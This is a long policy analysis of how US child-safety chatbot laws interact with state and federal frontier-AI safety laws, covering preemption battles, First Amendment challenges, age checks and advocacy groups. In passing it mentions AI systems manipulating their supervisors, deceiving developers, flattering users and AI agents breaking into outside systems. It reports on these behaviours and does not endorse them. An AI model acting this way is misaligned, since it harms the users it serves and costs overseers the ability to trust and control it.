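| The same training method caused both faults | No | No |

The company could respond to the flattery by adding instructions and filters to accounts it believes belong to minors, which is cheap and would not change the stranger's access. Or it could change how it rewards the model, which might reduce the model's tendency to please users, including the stranger. Either response would satisfy Adam's Law, which requires reasonable measures to protect children.

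Even if the better repair stops a model from flattering people, the model still contains the information it learned about pathogens, and a determined user may find another way to get it. The example also depends on the two faults having a common cause. If the model helped with weapons only because of what it learned about biology, reducing flattery would not prevent that help.

A different company might run a companion app on the same model. California would require that company to study the app's risks to children, while SB 53 would require the developer to study the weapons risk but not the app's effects on children. The app's operator may know nothing about the weapons tests, and nobody would have to combine the two sets of findings.

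### Would broader rules serve everyone?

Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, thinks product testing for children would help other people too. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which has to pass a test before parents rely on it. He preferred the first version of California's AB 1064, which would have made developers put their models through a safety audit. He argues that the benefits would reach well beyond children if testers asked in general what harm a product does and how to stop it.

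That is a good argument for an open-ended audit of the underlying model, but a much weaker one for testing how a chatbot answers teenagers, just as a crash test of a car seat doesn't show whether its fabric burns. Weiss also calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation for children, and a company that can tell who is a child can limit its improvements to children. Public Knowledge similarly complains that the GUARD Act would leave companies largely free to treat adults as they choose.

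Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, favours safety by design. She would regulate how companies build a product instead of each harm it causes, because such rules can also cover risks nobody has thought of yet. She told Transformer that adults are as vulnerable as children to flattery and manipulation, so a safer design would benefit everyone. Her argument plausibly applies to loss of control too, since a model that is good at steering lonely users might also steer the staff who supervise it. It applies less easily to pathogens or hacking, because an attacker already wants the dangerous answer and the model doesn't have to manipulate him into taking it.

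ITIF opposes rules against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It considers the term too vague for a statute because users disagree about where politeness becomes flattery, which is a fair objection to a law that imposes fines. But the evidence it cites helps its opponents. In a study in *Science*, users preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, which implies that competition will not solve the problem. ITIF also cites Anthropic's finding that only 9 per cent of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. At that rate, a teenager who received 50 replies a day would get four or five sycophantic ones.

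Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked for OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, worries about a patchwork of laws that address different risks in different ways. Transformer reports that he would ideally like federal transparency and audit rules for frontier companies that also cover risks to children. The companion app in the example illustrates the sort of gap he has in mind. But the combined bills, which were the closest the states came to his idea, failed, so two separate laws may protect people better if they can pass.

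In *AI & Child Safety*, written soon after the Raines sued OpenAI, Anton Leicht says that narrow fixes such as age gates and special modes for children will fail because children lie about their age, open new accounts or talk their parents into giving them an adult one. He also thinks that once a company has the required system, it can answer any complaint by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school broke the rules. Meanwhile, he argues, the public loses interest, and legislators miss a rare chance to set rules for persuasive AI that cover people of any age.

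Adam's Law partly addresses Leicht's concern because it goes well beyond an age gate, though only to protect children. His own remedy might not cover catastrophic risk either. He would have the government set safety goals and license private bodies to work out how companies should meet them, but he recommends this for near-term harms "rather than long-term risks". His warning about shallow tests still applies to both child safety and catastrophic risk. A company can train a model to pass a fixed set of questions about suicide or viruses without making it safe in other conversations.

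### Evidence on age checks

The evidence is weaker than Leicht's claim that age limits "exist everywhere and really work nowhere". After Louisiana and other states required age checks on pornography sites, researchers found that some users turned to VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), which summarises this work, adds that such sites gained many British visitors in the month after Britain began enforcing its rules. Leicht says VPN downloads also surged in Britain and that minors drove much of the increase. But adults who don't want to show identification have the same reasons to leave, and traffic figures can't show how many children the checks stopped.

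Age checks make few mistakes in favourable conditions. ITIF reports that Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces, has a success rate of 99.3 per cent for 13- to 17-year-olds. At that rate, Yoti would still misjudge more than 90,000 of the roughly 13 million American teenagers who use chatbots. The success rate also leaves out children who use a parent's account.

Most state laws on pornography apply to a site when at least a third of its content is pornographic. This test doesn't suit chatbots, which write each reply on request and so have no stock of content to measure. Tech Policy Press warns that strict checks could push children towards foreign providers or open models, which anyone can download and run at home. Those products may also have the weakest safeguards against attackers. A badly designed child safety rule could therefore add a little to catastrophic risk by enlarging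 the market for them, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

ITIF objects that identity checks also burden adults, because they make people reveal who they are and shut out adults without government documents. It would instead let parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which would signal to apps and websites that the user is a minor. The flag would ease the privacy problem, but it would work only if parents knew about it and used it. ITIF supports crisis protocols but warns that bans would deprive teenagers of help at hours when no adult is available.

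Public Knowledge is more concerned about open models. It argues that if the law held developers liable for whatever strangers built with their models, small teams would stop publishing them, while OpenAI could afford the lawsuits. Public Knowledge would instead hold whoever deploys a model responsible for harm to users of any age. That is sensible for a companion app but dangerous for a model that can help with weapons, because nobody can recall published weights and the person who deploys them may be the attacker. Applying developer liability only above a computing threshold like the one in SB 53 would spare most small teams.

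### Challenges under the First Amendment

In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on adult websites. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much further states can go, mostly in social media cases. A federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors' social media use in February 2026 (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, 2026). In June another judge blocked Nebraska's rules on age checks and parental consent but kept a dashboard for parents (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). The same month a federal appeals court sided with Ohio's restrictions, to the dismay of Masnick and Gellis, who covered the decision on Techdirt.

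In August a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which writes its own sentences, although the judge in the Garcia case was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech.

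Several chatbot requirements are vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. FIRE objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that it says would let the state punish chatbots for speech it considers misleading or harmful. The bill would also shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over state-written warnings that websites must display (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). A notice that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend than a warning because it is factual and does not discourage anyone from using the product.

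xAI has been the most active challenger among AI developers. In October 2026 it persuaded a federal appeals court to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology for the time being, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). In a suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the company argued that developing an AI model is itself an "expressive act", JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported. If courts accepted that theory, even rules on how companies train and test models could count as limits on speech.

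Frontier transparency laws face a similar threat, because a law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome can depend on which of three tests a court applies:

- **Zauderer**, the most lenient, lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome.
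- **Central Hudson**, the intermediate test, also requires that the law directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive it.

The leading case is xAI's December 2025 lawsuit against California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The case is not about children or catastrophic risk. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he applied the intermediate test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

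A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. Almost 30 others signed that brief, including child safety organisations and technology safety groups. These groups share an interest in the case, whatever they think of each other's bills. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that asks for a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about products.

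An earlier child safety case may be a worse precedent for frontier laws. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they were addressing those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court applied strict scrutiny because companies would have had to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. Adam's Law and SB 53 both require companies to assess risks and publish information about how they handle them. The duties most likely to reduce both harm to children and catastrophic risk are therefore among the hardest to defend in court.

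One advantage of SB 53 is that a company can judge whether its model would help make a weapon without deciding what children should read. But courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger, and experts certainly disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but paused a duty to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court drew a similar line for AI, frontier developers might still have to publish the safety procedures they follow, but they could keep their assessment of the danger private.

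## How has child safety affected the fight in Congress over state AI laws?

Congress could override most state AI laws with a single statute, whereas judges decide challenges to them one at a time. Supporters of preemption have tried repeatedly since May 2025, usually offering child safety advocates an exemption or a reward, but had not succeeded by early December 2026. Child safety has helped protect all state AI laws from preemption, including the frontier laws, mainly because its advocates didn't trust these offers. The 2026 proposals were narrower than those of 2025 and came closer to separating child safety laws from frontier laws.

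### How a carve-out could work

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 48 senators want to override state AI laws, 14 would agree if child safety laws were exempt, and 38 are opposed for other reasons. A bill without the exemption fails with 48 votes, but one with it passes with 62 and voids every state frontier safety law. Those laws had survived only because the 14 senators, who had nothing against them, objected to overriding child safety laws.

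The example holds only if the 14 senators trust the carve-out. They may fear that a court will read it narrowly, or that states will need to act on harms nobody has noticed yet. They would then vote against the whole package, and their concern for child safety would protect state laws that have nothing to do with children. They may also ask for a new federal law on children in return for their votes, in which case that law would pass but states would lose their frontier laws.

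### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that would "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to use. Budget bills cannot be filibustered, so this one needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

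Republicans had few votes to spare in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of those with doubts about the ban on state AI laws. She was a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and her state had a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the Senate effort. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

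That condition undid much of the exemption. Any chatbot law with serious duties burdens companies, and a company could have asked a court to find the burden undue. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had passed national protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

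The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, since Cruz himself voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. Child safety was also not the only objection, as 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban in defence of states' powers. But the carve-out, which won over one senator for about a day, was the last serious attempt to save the ban.

No state had a frontier safety law yet. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and Governor Newsom would sign SB 53 three months later. A five-year ban with an exemption for children could have made both laws unenforceable until 2030. Blackburn's distrust of the exemption therefore helped keep Congress from blocking frontier laws that she had not been trying to protect. This is the best evidence in the dispute that child safety helped those laws.

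### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump called for a single federal standard and said it could be written to protect children. Thirty-six attorneys general urged Congress to refuse, citing harm to children from chatbots among their reasons. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill would not include preemption. Supporters of preemption do not appear to have published a text, so it's impossible to tell whether a better exemption for children would have changed the result.

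Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so his order of 11 December used federal agencies to pressure the states. It told the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal statute overriding state rules.

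The order's exemption for child safety applied only to the draft statute, in which the advisers were not to propose overriding lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. It did not limit the task force. State laws on frontier AI had no exemption, and the order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, a description that opponents could easily apply to SB 53.

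The order did not stop the states, which by June 2026 were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The exemption may have encouraged legislators to choose chatbots as a safer subject, and an advocate for Tennessee's combined bill argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions. But chatbot bills had other causes, and Illinois passed a frontier AI law anyway.

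### What the litigation task force has done

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. The department does not appear to have sued any state over a chatbot law for minors or a frontier safety law. Of these two subjects, only child safety had any exemption in the order, so the exemption can't explain the apparent lack of lawsuits over both.

The Justice Department's best-documented intervention on a related subject came in August 2026, in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It cited Trump's December order and argued that Minnesota defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law, giving the example of an AI image of a shirtless man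 in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state rules could harm national and economic security. It is unclear whether the task force or another part of the department wrote the filing.

The case shows that the promise about child safety can mean little in practice. The department sided with the company even though Minnesota's legislators had passed the ban almost unanimously and the sexualised images that xAI's Grok had produced around New Year included many of children. The law also protects adults, but if that meant it was not a child safety law, many other laws that help children by protecting everyone would be excluded too.

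The administration has also targeted a different kind of state law. In July it published a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Colorado had already repealed the ban.

In November the Justice Department created another AI task force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body. It is unclear whether the older task force will continue alongside it.

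### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the recommendations called for in the December order. The first section covered child protection and proposed age checks and tools for parents. The White House also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children.

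A generally applicable law, such as a ban on possessing child abuse images, covers conduct whether or not anyone used AI. California's SB 243 doesn't qualify because it applies only to companion chatbots. Read strictly, the framework protected fewer children's laws than the December order, which mentioned child safety without limiting it to generally applicable laws. Frontier safety laws had even less protection because they regulate the development of AI models. The White House had rejected Utah's bill combining frontier rules with child safety duties the month before, so adding duties about children did not guarantee its approval of frontier rules.

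### The Great American AI Act

The moratorium would have replaced state laws with almost nothing, but on 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that included federal rules on frontier models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the sponsors released the 269-page text for comment before introducing it.

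Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, much as California already required. They would also have had to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Illinois requires a yearly audit but does not license auditors. The federal auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate to address catastrophic risk and whether it was obeying the law. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation.

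The federal definition of an incident was in some ways better than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that companies would have had to report incidents even if nobody was hurt. A developer might therefore have had to report something like the break-in at Hugging Face. But the federal definition left out models deceiving their developers, which California's includes.

The draft had no exemption for child safety. It exempted laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after a model is deployed, and its sponsors could argue that these exemptions covered most chatbot laws. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The office also named a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks.

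In *Congress Should Do Something*, the AI law researcher Bullock (2026) doubted that the effect would be so limited. He expected judges to consider what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the sales ban in effect did so. By the same reasoning, a state could not regulate training by presenting the law as a regulation of the finished chatbot.

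A state might require a company to stop its chatbot from simulating romance with minors. If the company can comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, the law concerns deployment and probably survives. If the company can comply only by retraining the model, a judge could find that the law regulates development and is void. The outcome would depend on engineering evidence and could change as the technology changed. A requirement to show a helpline to suicidal users would be much more likely to survive, because the company can meet it without changing the model.

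Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct. He was less sure whether it would override the many chatbot laws like Idaho's, which apply to operators but might in practice require changes to how models are trained. Child safety advocates opposed the draft, and this uncertainty gave them good reason to.

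He also predicted that many of them would support the bill or become neutral if its sponsors could show that it replaced only the three state frontier laws. If he is right, child safety groups were defending the frontier laws only while their own laws were in danger. He predicted the same response from most people in AI safety, who he thought would see federal audits as a fair exchange. On those terms, the state frontier laws would have lost most of their defenders in both groups, few of whom would have considered it a defeat.

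AI safety groups used the popularity of children's laws to oppose the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that states had already done far more than the draft on "child safety and consumer protections". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling.

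This opposition was a setback for frontier safety. Trahan had backed the draft partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, and a freeze would also block the stronger laws they might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He considered it politically senseless to threaten popular children's laws in a bill that offered nothing on child safety. Broad preemption thus led child safety advocates to oppose a federal frontier law they might otherwise have ignored.

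### An offer to trade

A week after the draft appeared, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Axios, that the White House was negotiating a more direct bargain with senators. It would combine a three-year block on state AI laws with three online safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of people, and age verification. Blackburn, who had ended the 2025 compromise, was leading work on the text.

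The offer addressed the objection she had raised a year earlier, that Congress should not restrain the states before it had protected children itself. It also shows that the White House saw child safety as a way to win votes for preemption, which is evidence that the carve-out mechanism is real. There was still no agreed text by 12 June, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), and no such package had become law by December. Free speech groups also opposed the package because of its children's measures.

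Passing the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for blocking state AI laws would not have replaced the protections in those laws. The act is mainly about social media and does not address whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon. Whether a state's law on frontier models survived would have depended entirely on how the negotiators defined the laws to be blocked.

### The federal bills on chatbots and minors

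Congress had many children's bills to bargain with. The five in the table received much of the attention. The description of their requirements comes mostly from Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would require | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Age verification, no AI companions for minors, and disclosure that a chatbot is not human | Senate Judiciary Committee, unanimous |
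| KIDS Act | Representative Guthrie (R) | Policies on harms to minors and parental controls; chatbots must tell minors that they are AI and not licensed professionals | House, 267–117 |
| CHATBOT Act | Senator Cruz (R) | Family accounts for children, parental consent for teenagers, and limits on targeted advertising | Senate Commerce Committee, unanimous |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Senators Curtis (R) and Schiff (D) | Age verification, risk assessments, a published safety policy, a crisis protocol and a yearly independent audit | Introduced |
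| AI LEAD Act | Senators Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Liability for developers and deployers whose AI systems cause harm, with a right to sue in federal court | Introduced |

The GUARD Act has the strictest limits on access, while Cruz's bill largely lets parents decide. Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, a different CHATBOT Act, would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and is not specifically about children.

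John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Of the five bills, it is the closest to California's Adam's Law and to the methods of frontier regulation. It would make the FTC set up an incident reporting system, and it would ban chatbots that give a misleading impression of being human, as well as advertising to child users.

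The AI LEAD Act is the only one of the five bills that might do much about catastrophic risk, because it covers any kind of harm to consumers and businesses. Like the SAFE KIDS Act, it had not passed a committee by August. The bills that advanced dealt mainly with age limits, parental controls and disclosure.

Steptoe listed several more bills that had only been introduced. Senator Jon Husted had introduced two versions of his CHAT Act. The second, written with Senator Andy Kim, would sort companion chatbots into tiers with different limits on use. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would require safer design when a company knows a user is a minor. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks proposed rules much like those of SB 243. A bill from Representative Blake Moore would ban toys with chatbots, as New York later did. Representative Valerie Foushee's People-First Chatbot Act would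 require monthly risk assessments for all chatbots, whatever the user's age.

### The House package and its Senate rival

On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that limits debate and requires support from two-thirds of those voting, so the bill passed with 11 more votes than it needed. It began in March as a package of 12 bills that a committee approved on party lines, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

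The March version of the KIDS Act would have prevented states from passing stricter laws on the subjects it covered. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, negotiated a change that let states go further than the federal standard. "The KIDS Act is a floor, not the ceiling," he told the House. Preemption had been an obstacle to bipartisan support, which the sponsors gained by giving up most of the preemption. A child safety carve-out in an AI statute would not have protected state children's laws from the March version, because the preemption was in a children's bill.

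Pallone's change did not satisfy the senators behind the Kids Online Safety Act. The House bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against listed harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. The Senate bill would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms such as eating disorders. A company with a sensible written policy might comply with the House bill even if its product still hurt children, but under a duty of care it could be held liable for the product's design. Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the House version.

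Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, said social media companies could use the House bill to defend themselves in the lawsuits they already faced. Free speech groups objected to both bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would check everyone's age to avoid liability, even though the House bill did not explicitly require it.

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and three other proposals, including one on family accounts for chatbots. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the votes were unanimous. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn.

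In mid-November senators were still trying to pass children's legislation before the session ended. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill included a measure by Hawley and Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that had promoted or facilitated the abuse. The two senators had also just introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration, the problem that the Texas mother had described to the Senate in 2025. By early December none of the five bills in the table had become law.

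### All state laws, or only its own?

No federal statute has overridden the states' AI laws, so frontier laws and chatbot laws have both survived. In 2025, concern about child safety was a good part of the reason, because the proposed ban on state laws was so broad that its exemption for children looked unreliable. The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. Child safety advocates still opposed the Great American AI Act, but largely because, as worded, it might have overridden their own laws too.

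Its sponsors responded with a narrower bill. According to Steptoe, their FRONTIER Act, which had been introduced by August, would have stopped states from adding new transparency requirements about catastrophic risk. It would not have affected laws protecting children, so supporters of those laws would have had little reason of their own to object. The carve-out theory predicts this separation of child safety from catastrophic risk, although the bill also offered strong federal rules on frontier models in exchange for limiting the states.

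Transformer reported in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), that Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Child safety probably did not cause this change, since the earlier version already spared state laws protecting children. A Senate draft in September would still have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

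Concern about child safety has protected all state AI laws from broad federal preemption, but it gives state laws on frontier models little protection from a bill that would preempt only them. Defending those laws would take supporters who care about catastrophic risk, unless a federal replacement were good enough to make losing them acceptable.

The next Congress will be less supportive of preemption, though the subject may well return. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. They will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Republican senators had already blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump can also veto a bill that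 leaves the states free to regulate. Any children's bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in January will have to start again, and passing it could require a new compromise over state laws.

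## Who stands behind the two kinds of bill?

Advocates for children and for frontier safety both fought attempts to override state AI laws, but they didn't necessarily want the same laws. A few lawmakers have sponsored both kinds of bill. Frontier safety groups have often backed rules for children, but children's groups have mostly sided with frontier safety groups when a frontier bill also covered children or when laws they supported were in danger. The two kinds of bill share more opponents than supporters.

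### Hawley and Blumenthal

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal addressed both catastrophic risk and child safety in their 2023 framework. The senators proposed licensing powerful models, protecting children and letting people sue AI companies that harmed them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed text by the end of that year, Inside Privacy reported.

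On 29 September 2025, about two weeks after Hawley's hearing with bereaved parents, the pair introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which covers only powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, deception of its operators, an attack by a foreign adversary or serious damage to the labour market.

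The bill is milder than a licensing regime because it only requires developers to take part in testing. It doesn't let the department stop the release of a system that does badly. But within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent form of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, which could include nationalisation.

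The bill does not mention children, but it defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any system that departs from its designers' rules. A chatbot that flirted with a child against its operator's rules would qualify. Meta's chatbots might not have, because Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children.

The GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on AI companions for minors, dates from the same autumn and has already cleared the Judiciary Committee. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on the risk evaluation bill. Child safety may be easier to pass, but the bills also went to different committees. Both senators sit on the Judiciary Committee, while the risk evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had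 led the Senate effort to block state AI laws.

By then AI agents had broken into several outside systems, and the senators' letter argued that industry-led evaluations were "not enough". At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said that AI agents were "a product" and that their makers should answer for serious harm if they had built the agents recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents.

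The persistence reading fits these two senators well. They took up chatbots without dropping frontier models, and Hawley now makes the same product-liability argument about rogue agents that families had made against chatbot companies.

### Sponsors in the states

Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's combined bill, HB 286, also sponsored HB 438, the state's bill on companion chatbots. HB 438 would have barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm and required companies to get a minor's consent before using their data. Legislative leaders supported HB 438 while backing away from HB 286, according to Deseret News, but HB 438 later failed in the Senate. Fiefia later criticised AI companies' political money in his campaign for the state Senate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he won his race in June 2026 and promised to keep working on AI.

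Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes in New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen in Illinois, sponsored rules on both frontier AI and chatbots. In California, Scott Wiener wrote the frontier bills, while Steve Padilla, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks wrote the main chatbot bills.

Support for combining the two subjects extended beyond these sponsors. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump to defend such legislation after the White House attacked HB 286. Their letter mentioned both "risks at leading AI labs" and protecting young people, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. Signing a letter takes much less effort than sponsoring a bill, but these legislators publicly disagreed with a president of their own party.

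### The advocacy groups

| Group | Main cause | Support for the other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Children's bills, such as California's AB 1064 | Opposed a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have covered frontier laws too |
| Bereaved parents | Lawsuits and rules on social media and chatbots | Nine parents wrote in support of Utah's combined bill |
| Child First Policy Center | Child protection in Utah | Defended Utah's combined bill |
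| Encode | Frontier laws, as a sponsor of SB 53 | Backed Adam's Law at an early stage |
| Secure AI Project | Rules for frontier AI | Backed combined bills in Nebraska and Tennessee |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI safeguards, including the risk evaluation bill | Defended Utah's combined bill as a children's bill |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Catastrophic risk | Cited state child safety laws when it opposed preemption |

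Jennie DeSerio wrote the parents' letter, and eight others whose children had died or suffered harm after extended use of AI-driven platforms signed it. Her son Mason died by suicide in 2022. She says TikTok's algorithm had filled his feed with videos about suicide. In the letter, the parents called HB 286 "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country". DeSerio told Deseret News that the bill would bring transparency to companies that had put engagement before children's health. Her argument supports the whole bill, but it is no evidence that the parents would have campaigned for its rules on catastrophic risk alone.

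Common Sense Media likewise opposed preemption out of concern for children. Its *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* complained that Congress would undo New York's new protections against AI-generated child abuse material and dangerous companion chatbots.

Frontier safety groups have tried harder to help child safety bills than child safety groups have to help frontier bills. Encode supported Adam's Law, which contains nothing on catastrophic risk. The Secure AI Project promoted bills with duties to protect children that California's SB 53 had not included. These groups stood to gain, since a frontier bill that also protected children might attract more votes, but the duties would have bound companies regardless of the groups' motives.

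The funding for this work is harder to trace than that of election groups, because American non-profits generally do not have to name their donors publicly. One exception is the Tech Oversight Project, which worked on chatbot bills in California and New York and receives money from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) discloses that the Omidyar Network also funds its publisher, Tech Policy Press.

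### Are children a cover for something else?

Utah's House Speaker, Mike Schultz, said HB 286 failed because it "went well beyond protecting kids" into "troubling" regulatory territory. The Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, objected that Utah should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Neither man accused anyone of bad faith, but their objections imply that supporters were using children to win votes for a different kind of law.

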